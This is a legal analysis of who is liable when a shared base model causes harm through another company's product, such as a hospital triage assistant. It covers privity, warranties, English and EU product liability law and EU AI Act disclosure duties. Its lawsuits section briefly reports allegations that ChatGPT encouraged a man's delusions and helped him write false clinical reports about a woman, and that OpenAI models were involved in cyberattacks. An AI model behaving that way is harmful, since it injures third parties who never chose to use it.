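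If a court held the provider 30% responsible, the provider would owe the hospital $270,000, more than eleven times the $24,000 it would pay through the capped contracts. But the hospital would first have to show that the provider was itself liable to the patient, which is difficult for the reasons already described. A clause in the hospital's contract might also limit claims against the integrator's suppliers. And under terms like OpenAI's, the provider could then try to recover the $270,000 from the fine-tuner through the uncapped indemnity the fine-tuner gave as a customer.

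Warranties may offer another way round privity in the United States. When a business sells goods, the law normally implies a promise that they are fit for ordinary use. Section 2-318 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted in some form, offers states three alternative rules for extending the seller's warranties to certain people who didn't buy the goods.

| Alternative | Who can rely on the seller's warranty | Patient | Hospital |
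|---|---|---|---|
| A | The buyer's family, household and house guests, for physical injury | No | No |
| B | Any individual whom the goods could reasonably be expected to affect, for physical injury | Possibly | No |
| C | Any person, including a company, whom the goods could reasonably be expected to affect | Possibly | Possibly |

Some states have written their own version, and California adopted none of the three alternatives. Courts in some states go further than the text, particularly for physical injuries. But all three alternatives apply to goods, which may not include access to a model over the internet. They also extend only warranties that already exist. A seller that promises its buyer quality can't withhold that promise from the people the section protects against physical injury, but it can usually avoid making any promise by selling "as is".

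OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation, so an injured patient in a state with Alternative B could try to rely on that warranty, though the claim isn't promising. The patient would have to persuade a court that an API counts as goods, and OpenAI would point to the choice of Californian law in its contract.

### Other lawsuits against AI companies

The AI case that comes closest to treating a software supplier as a decision-maker is Derek Mobley's suit against Workday. Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected more than a hundred of his job applications, and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to proceed (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval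 for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

*Mobley v. Workday* matters because the applicants did not need a contract claim against Workday. If an employer delegates part of its hiring decision to a supplier, the supplier may have to obey the same discrimination law as the employer. But this reasoning depends on the wording of the discrimination statutes, and it applies most naturally to an integrator like Workday. A company that trained the general model used in the screening tool has not clearly taken over any employer's decision.

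Most of the injury lawsuits are against OpenAI over ChatGPT. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California in San Francisco grouped several of them as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). This is an administrative step to save time and doesn't mean that the claims are valid. The cases may help settle whether a chatbot is a product, but they won't settle who is liable when one company trains the model and another builds the product, because OpenAI trained the model and sells ChatGPT directly to the public.

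Two other lawsuits concern harm allegedly caused by somebody else's use of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports a woman's allegation that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes claims for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The second lawsuit, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, concerns a victim of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Like the triage patient, these claimants did not choose to use the system. Their position is harder in one respect, because a person deliberately caused the harm and OpenAI can argue that this person alone was responsible.

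State governments have also sued, and they don't need privity because they are enforcing public law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Fortune, 2026). California followed on 16 November with *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*. According to Blycha and colleagues, that case follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents, including a July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and made misleading statements about safety.

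These are allegations, and the Californian case is less than three weeks old. If the state wins, the judgment could do much to clarify the care a provider must take before its model reaches any customer, but it would not necessarily compensate anyone. No American court appears to have decided in 2026 whether a model provider must pay for an injury caused by another company's product.

### Strict liability in England

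English law has had strict product liability since the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the Taskforce thinks it generally applies to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product, such as a self-driving car. Software on its own, or supplied as a service, is probably outside the Act. A patient hurt by a faulty model in a scanner may therefore have a claim without proving carelessness, while a patient hurt by the same fault in a web-based triage assistant probably does not, a difference that is hard to justify.

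The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, provisionally proposes extending the definition of a product to AI systems, including those supplied digitally. Its consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page also lists a rebuttable presumption that a product was defective, for cases where the evidence is exceptionally difficult. This would help a patient who cannot examine the model, because the provider would have to disprove the defect.

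The Commission also proposes to clarify who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply. This could decide the triage case, because if medical training counts as a substantial modification, the fine-tuner may become the main defendant and the model provider may avoid liability, even though the fault was already in the base model. A fair rule would keep the provider liable for any fault that the fine-tuner neither caused nor could reasonably have found.

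The reform would do little for the hospital's own financial losses, because the regime compensates consumers for injury and for certain damage to property. The final report should appear in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on it. Until it does, an English patient who wants to sue a model provider over a web-based product will almost always have to prove negligence.

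## The European Union's product liability rules and defective models

A patient in the European Union will soon have a much easier claim. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985 and makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they took every care. The patient doesn't need a contract with the manufacturer. The directive also treats software as a product, whether it is supplied on a disk, by download or over the internet. This mostly settles whether a model is a product or a service, a question that takes up much of an American lawsuit.

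### Where and when the rules apply

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. In May 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new, and a software update can be a substantial modification. A triage assistant that went on sale in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a big enough update in 2027.

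Member states have until 9 December to bring national laws implementing the directive into force. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The German government's bill expressly covered cloud software and AI systems, according to BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation for medical device companies. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Some of the other 22 states may have finished since the summer.

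Delay matters to patients because a directive doesn't by itself bind a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can. The patient might also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay, but few injured people will want to sue their government as well.

### Which companies the patient can sue

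The integrator is the manufacturer of the triage assistant. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. The EU rules thus settle the question Cardozo left open about the wheel maker. The patient can sue any of the liable companies for the full amount. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, as many model providers are, the patient can instead sue its importer or authorised representative inside the EU.

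The time limit also suits a long chain, because the patient's three years to sue start only when they know, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. If the patient has never heard of the base model, the three years may not start until its provider's name becomes known. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

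### Is a model behind an interface a component?

A base model is probably a component of the product built on it, though no court has decided this. A component can be intangible, and it can be a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product can't perform one of its functions. The European Parliament and Council give the example of live traffic data for a navigation system. A triage assistant that can't rank anyone without the base model's output depends on that model at least as heavily as the navigation system depends on traffic data.

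The definition of a manufacturer covers anyone who develops a product, and the preamble mentions "AI system providers" only as an example. This weakens any objection by a model provider that the preamble refers only to systems, which the EU AI Act distinguishes from models.

The provider's better argument is that a wrong answer is information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. In the *Krone* case (2021), an Austrian newspaper column told readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gives the same advice closely resembles that column. The triage assistant resembles it less, because it carries out a task, and the preamble states that software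 can cause damage "through its execution".

### Proving the defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. When a product is meant to prevent harm, like a smoke alarm, its failure to do so counts against it. The same seems true of a triage assistant that overlooks urgent patients. Warnings alone can't make a defective product safe, so a precise warning protects a provider less than it would under *Webb*. A ban on clinical use still has some effect because it changes what people can expect of the model, but courts also consider foreseeable uses.

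A product isn't defective just because a better version exists. A patient hurt after a bad update would need more evidence than the old version's correct ranking of the symptoms.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. Judges can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. They can also make a company present technical evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The duty to disclose is a big change in some countries, such as Germany, where civil procedure has generally had no such duty on this scale, according to Mondaq's *New Product Liability Directive*.

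The duty applies only to defendants. If the patient sues the integrator alone, the Directive doesn't help them get the model provider's logs. A careful lawyer will therefore sue the provider too, even if the integrator could afford to pay.

Courts must also presume some facts in the patient's favour, unless the defendant disproves them:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
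| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

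The last presumption is the most useful against an AI company, because the preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. The patient doesn't have to explain how the model works to show that proof is too difficult. Finland and Sweden have proposed an even easier test, though Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows it.

These presumptions could reverse the result for the 100 patients with delayed treatment, who all lose under English law because the delay harmed only 40 of them. In the EU, a patient who proves the defect can argue that lasting harm is typical of late treatment, so the court should presume that the defect caused it. The company would reply that each patient had a 60% chance of suffering the same harm anyway. That might rebut the presumption in countries where courts accept the more probable explanation, but German courts usually require near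 certainty. All 100 might therefore win in Germany, and the company would pay for 60 injuries it didn't cause.

Copies of the same model version are identical, so one successful claim could help other patients. The directive's preamble allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Member states must also publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the European Commission will keep a public database of them. Hospitals could learn about a flaw in a shared base model from these judgments, but it would take years, and there would be no judgment to publish if the companies settled.

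### Liability after the sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. That is fair to a bicycle maker, which can't alter a bicycle after selling it. The Directive removes this defence for defects in software, updates or related services that remain within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or agrees to let another company supply them.

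If the provider's summer update makes the assistant worse at judging how urgent chest pain is, the integrator is probably liable even though it changed nothing, because it agreed to a product whose base model could change. The provider is also liable, since the update was its own. If the flaw were instead in the systems that run the model, the provider would struggle to argue that the defect arose after the product went on the market, because it controls those systems.

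A manufacturer may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere. If the product remains within the manufacturer's control, the relevant time seems to include the whole period of control. A provider that serves the same model for three years would then have to keep up with new testing methods throughout.

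Under the EU rule, a company that can update its product has control whether or not it does so, so the rule doesn't discourage safety updates in the way English law might. The Directive doesn't oblige anyone to release updates, but a manufacturer can be liable if its product lacks an update needed for safety.

A provider of downloadable weights can't install a corrected version on a customer's computers, and a manufacturer isn't liable for the lack of an update if one was available and the owner ignored it. The manufacturer would still be liable for a flaw that was in the weights from the start, unless another exemption applied.

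### How fine-tuning changes the answer

The fine-tuner is itself a manufacturer because it develops and sells a medical model. For the model provider, the more important question is whether the extra training ends its own liability.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Turning a general model into a triage model might qualify, but a provider that advertises to healthcare companies should have foreseen that change.

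Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank the ways of customising a model by how deeply they change it. Writing prompts changes it little, fine-tuning changes it much more, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, goes further still. To decide which changes are substantial, they would combine the amount of computing used with an assessment of new or greater risks, and apply the same answer under the Directive and the AI Act. A single test would be simpler for companies. The risk assessment matters more for patients, because training on bad medical data can do a lot of harm even when it uses little computing.

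They also recommend keeping a copy of the base model for comparison. In the triage case, the comparison would show that the fine-tuner didn't introduce the fault.

A company that counts as a manufacturer only because it modified a product can avoid liability if the defect is in a part that the modification didn't affect. This rule makes sense for a refurbished washing machine with its original motor, but it is hard to apply to a neural network, because ordinary fine-tuning changes parameters throughout the model. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original parameters unchanged and add a small set of new ones, but these can still affect any answer.

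Under the definition of control, a modification is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer consents to it. Providers often consent, either by selling fine-tuning as a service or by releasing models under open licences that let anyone modify them. Read literally, the definition could make a provider liable even for faults that a fine-tuner introduced. A court might well reject that reading for a public licence, since the provider doesn't know who is using it. The reading is more persuasive when the fine-tuning runs on the provider's own computers.

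A component maker has one further defence if it can prove that the defect comes from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. American component suppliers make a similar argument. The defence would work well if the model were simply unsuited to triage, but less well if it wrongly classifies chest pain as minor wherever it is used.

### Open models

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes a model for research and an integrator builds it into a commercial product, a patient injured by a defect in the model can sue the integrator under the Directive, but not the university.

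It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a company gives away a model, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss weights. A free product can still be supplied commercially, and free weights may attract customers to a company's paid services. Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant preparing to launch an app, suspects that the business context matters more than the lack of a charge. That is probably right, though courts will have to decide how close the connection to the business must be. If the exemption applies, the fine-tuner and the integrator remain liable to the patient for the base model's faults.

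### What contracts can still do

No contract can limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person, so the $100 cap in the home symptom checker's terms would have no effect against an injured user in the EU. National laws can't cap liability either. Germany's old law capped it at €85 million for injuries from the same defect, an amount that a flaw in a widely used model could exceed.

Contracts can still affect which company ultimately bears the cost. Under national law, a company that has compensated the patient may seek recourse, meaning repayment from the other liable companies. Suppose the patient wins €900,000, and a court holds the provider 50% responsible, the fine-tuner 30% and the integrator 20%. The fine-tuner's liability to the integrator is capped at €60,000. The provider and the fine-tuner have capped their liability to each other at €24,000, but the fine-tuner may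 also have given an uncapped indemnity like the one in OpenAI's terms. Assume these terms are valid and everyone can pay.

| Who pays the patient first | Fine-tuner's indemnity to the provider | Integrator bears | Fine-tuner bears | Provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | No | €390,000 | €60,000 | €450,000 |
| Integrator | Yes | €390,000 | €510,000 | €0 |
| Provider | No | €180,000 | €24,000 | €696,000 |
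| Provider | Yes | €180,000 | €720,000 | €0 |

Without the indemnity, the provider bears at least €450,000, compared with €24,000 when claims pass up the chain one contract at a time. The integrator can claim directly against the provider, and the two companies have no contract that caps liability. Privity usually protects the provider, but here it prevents the provider from relying on a liability cap. The indemnity restores that protection unless the fine-tuner goes bankrupt.

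A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree to waive recourse against that company. To qualify, the company must have fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. A small fine-tuner could ask the integrator for such a waiver, but the fine-tuner would still be fully liable to the patient and bound by its indemnity to the model provider.

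The rule leaves some doubt about whether larger companies can agree these waivers. A court might infer that a large provider can't, because the European Parliament and Council would have had little need to authorise the waivers if any company could already agree one. But the ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person, and the Directive otherwise leaves recourse to national law, so most liability caps between businesses will probably survive.

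### The patient's claim and the hospital's

A German patient injured by an assistant launched in 2027 would have a very good claim against the integrator. The assistant's whole purpose was to spot urgent cases, and its records would show that it put this patient near the back of the queue. The claim against the model provider is less certain, because the patient must also show that the base model was defective as a component, but that claim still looks far better than the same one in England. A mistake by the nurse wouldn't reduce what the companies owe the patient.

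The hospital can't claim for its own losses, because the Directive compensates only natural persons. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. The costs of replacing the assistant and paying staff overtime are purely financial losses, which are excluded even for individuals. Discrimination on its own is also excluded, so a job applicant in Derek Mobley's position would have no claim under these rules.

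However, someone who takes over an injured person's rights can bring the claim in their place. The hospital or its insurer might therefore recover from the model provider the €900,000 in compensation that the hospital paid to the patient, if national law or an agreement with the patient transfers the claim. German health insurers already take over patients' claims automatically for treatment they have funded. They see cases from many hospitals, so they have both a financial reason to look for a shared flaw and a better chance of finding one.

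A hospital that only uses the assistant isn't its manufacturer, so the patient would have to sue the hospital under ordinary national law. If the hospital trains its own version, it may become a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people and businesses sue over a company's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

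Axel Voss, the German politician who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that victims would face 27 different national systems. Technology industry groups answered that the new product liability rules and the AI Act already covered the main risks, and that another law would add cost and confusion. The industry groups are largely right about the triage patient. Voss has a stronger case for the rejected job applicant, whose loss the product liability rules exclude. The proposal would have helped the hospital less. It would have made existing claims easier to prove without creating new ones, and in countries such as Germany a business generally can't sue a stranger for carelessly causing it a purely financial loss.

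## What the EU AI Act makes model providers tell the companies that build on them

Product liability law applies only after an injury, but the EU AI Act requires some companies to share information before one occurs. The Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products. Article 25 covers suppliers of high-risk AI systems and of the parts inside them. The EU rewrote much of it in July 2026, and it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

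Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), so the triage integrator should eventually benefit from both articles. For now, only Article 53 applies, and it doesn't expressly require the provider to pass on its own test results.

### Article 53 and Annex XII

Article 53(1)(b) requires a model provider to supply documentation to companies that intend to build its model into an AI system. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own duties under the Act. Providers must make it available without waiting for a request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

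The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information a provider must give companies that build on its model. The provider must describe the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable use policy, its licence and its release date. The required technical details include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the tools a customer needs to integrate it. The provider must also describe the type and origin of its data and how it curated them.

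None of this would reveal the triage flaw, because Annex XII doesn't mention test results, error rates, known failures or past incidents. A model card, a standard summary to which *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) compares the documentation, reports a model's performance for different groups of people and its known failure modes. Annex XII lists neither, so the comparison overstates what the documentation must contain. Article 53(1)(a) does require providers to record "the results of [the model's] evaluation" (text on Better Regulation), but only the authorities can ask for that record.

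The integrator's best argument is that Annex XII is only a minimum. If a provider knows that its model understates some symptoms and that medical companies use it, the provider can't easily claim that a page of file formats and licence terms gave those companies a good understanding of the model's limitations. No court appears to have ruled on this argument. The duty is also subject to the protection of trade secrets, which a reluctant provider could cite as a reason to withhold information.

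Providers must keep the documentation up to date. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider that releases a bad update must therefore revise the documentation. But Annex XII has no entry for changes in behaviour, so the revised documentation could differ from the old only in its date.

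The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an integrator using one of these models may have to wait another eight months for its documents.

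### What the Code of Practice adds

A provider can show that it complies by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code's transparency chapter includes a form that marks who should receive each piece of information.

| Information | Integrators receive it | AI Office can request it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes |
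| Name of the base model, if the model is a fine-tuned version | Yes | Yes |
| Sources of the data and how the provider cleaned them | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software the model needs | Yes | No |
| Subjects and languages the data cover | No | Yes |
| Checks for bias in the data | No | Yes |
| Training method and reasons for design choices | No | Yes |
| Results of the provider's evaluations | Not in the form | Yes, under Article 53 |

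The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Only integrators get the hardware and software details in Annex XII, so the annex is not quite a strict subset of what the authorities can obtain, although *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one. Those details have little to do with safety. The triage integrator would learn more from knowing which subjects the data cover. The form gives healthcare as an example of a subject, but the answer goes only to the authorities.

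The most useful part of the chapter for integrators is the right to request information. A provider that has signed the Code must publish contact details for requests and supply further information that an integrator needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own product and to comply with the Act. The provider must reply within a reasonable time, and within 14 days unless the circumstances are exceptional. Integrators can request information beyond the items in Annex XII, so the triage integrator could ask what the provider's tests show about chest pain.

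An integrator that doesn't suspect a problem with chest pain can ask only a general question, so the answer may be general too. The 14-day deadline also binds only companies that signed the Code of Practice, and Meta announced that it wouldn't sign. Providers that don't sign must still obey Article 53 but can choose how to comply.

Integrators may be unable to share the information they receive this way. The Code's introduction states that recipients must respect the confidentiality of the form's contents under Article 78 of the Act. An integrator that learns of the flaw from a provider's confidential reply might therefore be unable to warn the other 39, although each of them could ask the provider the same question.

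Providers must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. An injured patient's lawyer could use this documentation to show what customers knew at the time. The transparency chapter doesn't require providers to keep old versions of the model itself, which would be better evidence.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

Changing the base model doesn't necessarily give the medical language firm duties under Article 53. Under the Commission's guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*,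 2025). A fine-tuner that can't find out the original figure uses a substitute figure, which depends on whether the original model counts as posing systemic risk.

Few fine-tuners will use anywhere near a third of the computing that went into training the original model. For a model of a given size, the computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the original model was trained on 50 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a fine-tuner would have to train it on about 17 trillion more to reach a third. A medical firm with a billion tokens of clinical text would use about 0.002% of the original computing.

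The European Commission set a high threshold so that most companies could adapt models without taking on a provider's paperwork. Even above the threshold, a fine-tuner has to document only its changes and the new training data. These rules are sensible for a small firm that teaches a model to write adverts, but they work badly for medical triage, because the fine-tuner probably knows more than anyone about how the medical version behaves and Article 53 doesn't require it to share that knowledge with the integrator.

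Like Hacker and Holweg, Teichmann would look beyond the amount of computing and suggests considering how far the model's behaviour has changed and whether the new use is high-risk. The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could adopt such a test.

On a strict reading of the Act, a provider might owe documentation neither to a fine-tuner that alters its model nor to an integrator that buys the altered version. The provider owes documentation to companies that build its model into a *system*, but the fine-tuner sells a model rather than a system, and the integrator uses a model that is no longer the one the provider supplied.

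The integrator can make a good case that if the medical training was too slight to create a new model, the model inside the product must still be the provider's. The provider could respond that the Act's definition of a downstream provider mentions models supplied "based on contractual relations", and that the integrator's only contract is with the fine-tuner. If that argument succeeds, privity will limit access to information under a law that doesn't otherwise depend on contracts.

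Cursor's Composer 2 would exceed the Commission's threshold. Lee Robinson put the base model's share of the computing at a quarter, which implies that Cursor used about three times as much computing as the original training, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it probably counts as a model provider there, and the Code's form would require it to name Kimi to integrators. But most of Cursor's customers use a finished product and don't build systems from the model, so they still wouldn't be entitled to the form.

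### Article 25 after the 2026 amendments

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended Article 25 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The regulation mainly postpones the rules for high-risk systems, but it also strengthens two duties to share information.

Article 25(2) applies when one company takes over legal responsibility for another's AI system. A company does this by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if a hospital buys a general chatbot and sets it up to triage patients, the hospital becomes the system's provider under the Act, and the chatbot's maker has to cooperate with it.

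The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now lists what that cooperation includes, where relevant to complying with the Act. The original provider must give the new one targeted access for testing and enough technical documentation to assess compliance. It must also tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", which Annex XII leaves out.

Paragraph 2 probably doesn't bind a company that supplies only a model, so it is unlikely to help the triage integrator. It applies to the original provider of an AI *system*, and the Act treats a model as a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. The integrator built a new system around the AI laboratory's model rather than taking over an existing one. The distinction between models and systems may become hard to apply, because laboratories increasingly sell models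 together with web search, safety filters and other software, and some of those packages could count as systems.

A bare model supplier is more likely to come under paragraph 4, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a part of it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the system's provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of parts, so a supplier can no longer make the already weak argument that a model is not one of the listed "tools, services, components, or processes".

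Paragraph 4 doesn't mention known failures. Since the integrator has to manage foreseeable risks and show that its system is accurate, it can argue that it needs to know about them. But the two companies negotiate the wording of their contract, and a small integrator will often face a much larger supplier. The AI Office can recommend voluntary model contract terms, but it had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper.

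Paragraph 4 is also hard to apply when a fine-tuner is involved. The fine-tuner is clearly a third party that supplies a model to the integrator. A literal reading might also cover the base model's provider, because the base model ends up in the triage system, but it is hard to picture a written agreement between two companies that have never dealt with each other. If paragraph 4 binds only the fine-tuner, the fine-tuner may owe the integrator information that it doesn't have. It would have to negotiate with the model provider for that information, because it doesn't provide a high-risk system and so couldn't use paragraph 4 to get it.

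### Ruling out high-risk uses

In the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council, paragraph 2 imposes no duty on the original provider if the provider has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

There is a fair reason for this, since a company that makes a recipe chatbot shouldn't have to prepare safety documents just because a hospital ignored its instructions and used the chatbot for triage. But any provider might be able to avoid the duty by adding a single sentence to its terms of service.

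The terms that AI companies already use differ in how well they would fit the exemption. Google's ban on using the Gemini API in clinical practice is clear about medicine, though it wouldn't obviously cover a hiring tool. OpenAI's statement that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment is less clear, since ranking patients by urgency is arguably neither. OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, and a company can hardly claim to have clearly ruled out a use that it advertises. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy allowed healthcare uses if a qualified professional reviewed the output. That is permission with a condition, so it probably wouldn't qualify. (Where these terms cover only a model, paragraph 2 may not apply in the first place.)

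The exemption can reward the wrong behaviour. A provider that openly permits medical use has to disclose its system's known failures, but one that forbids it doesn't, even if it suspects that hospitals are ignoring the ban. That provider could keep the hospitals as customers and avoid asking what they do. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25, where it could say that a ban isn't clear if the provider contradicts it in advertising or knowingly fails to enforce it.

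Paragraph 4 has no such exemption, but a provider that forbids high-risk use can decline to sign an agreement. An integrator that went ahead anyway would breach its contract and lack documents it needs to comply with the Act. If the provider really wants to prevent high-risk use, that is a good outcome, because the integrator has to find a more suitable model.

### Open models

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare Article 53's documentation for integrators. To qualify, a provider must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model without charging for it, and must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

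The European Commission justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that openness brings transparency. Anyone can test an open model, but publishing the weights doesn't reveal what the developer's own tests found.

Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components "other than general-purpose AI models", so a laboratory that gives away a general model still needs a written agreement with integrators that use it in high-risk systems. It isn't obvious how the laboratory could make such an agreement with thousands of strangers who downloaded the model. The licence is a written agreement of a sort, but the Apache licence doesn't require the laboratory to provide any information. One practical solution would be to attach a public list of known limitations to the licence, so that every integrator and hospital could read it.

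### Dates, fines and complaints

The Article 25 duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A triage assistant may well fall into both groups. The earlier date then seems to apply, because being listed in Annex III is enough to make a system high-risk. For products with their own safety rules, the Commission can also limit some Article 25 duties where those rules protect people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify which duties.

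An integrator that launches the assistant before the relevant date can keep selling that type of system without meeting the new rules until the design changes significantly. A system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. Replacing the base model should count as a significant change, since the model does the ranking, but the regulation doesn't settle this. Without a significant change, a private hospital could be using a 2026 product in 2032 even though the integrator never had an Article 25 agreement.

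The original AI Act set no common fine for breaching Article 25. The 2026 regulation adds paragraphs 2 and 4 of that article to the list in Article 99(4), which allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for smaller ones. A model provider with €10 billion in turnover could in theory face a fine of €300 million for withholding information about the triage flaw, while its contract with the fine-tuner caps its liability at $24,000. Actual fines may be far lower, and none of the money would go to the hospital or the patient.

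An integrator can complain to the AI Office about a model provider under Article 89. The integrator has to identify the provider, describe the facts and explain which rule the provider has broken. Article 85 lets anyone, including a patient or a hospital, complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. That authority can ask the AI Office to obtain a model provider's documents if it needs them to assess a high-risk system. If the same company makes the model and the product, the AI Office usually supervises the product, unless it is a medical device.

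A complaint doesn't entitle anyone to receive compensation or even to see the documents the authority obtains. An integrator may also be reluctant to complain about a supplier it can't easily replace.

### What the triage integrator could demand

The table assumes that the integrator launches its assistant after the Article 25 duties begin to apply, or significantly changes an older one.

| | December 2026 | September 2028 |
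|---|---|---|
| From the model provider | Annex XII documents, plus answers within 14 days if the provider signed the Code | The same, and possibly a written agreement |
| From the fine-tuner | Whatever their contract provides | A written agreement on the information and access needed to comply |
| Known failures of the model | Arguably, as part of its limitations | A stronger claim, through the agreement |
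| If a supplier refuses | Complaint to the AI Office about the model provider | Also a complaint to the national authority about the fine-tuner |

Suppose that on 7 December 2026 the integrator asks a provider that has signed the Code which symptoms its model ranks as less urgent than they are. The integrator should normally have an answer by 21 December. The provider might send its test results, or reply that it has never tested the model on triage, which would also be useful to know. It might instead refuse, arguing that its customer is the fine-tuner, not the integrator. The integrator could then complain to the AI Office, but would probably have to choose between launching and delaying its product before the Office reached a decision.

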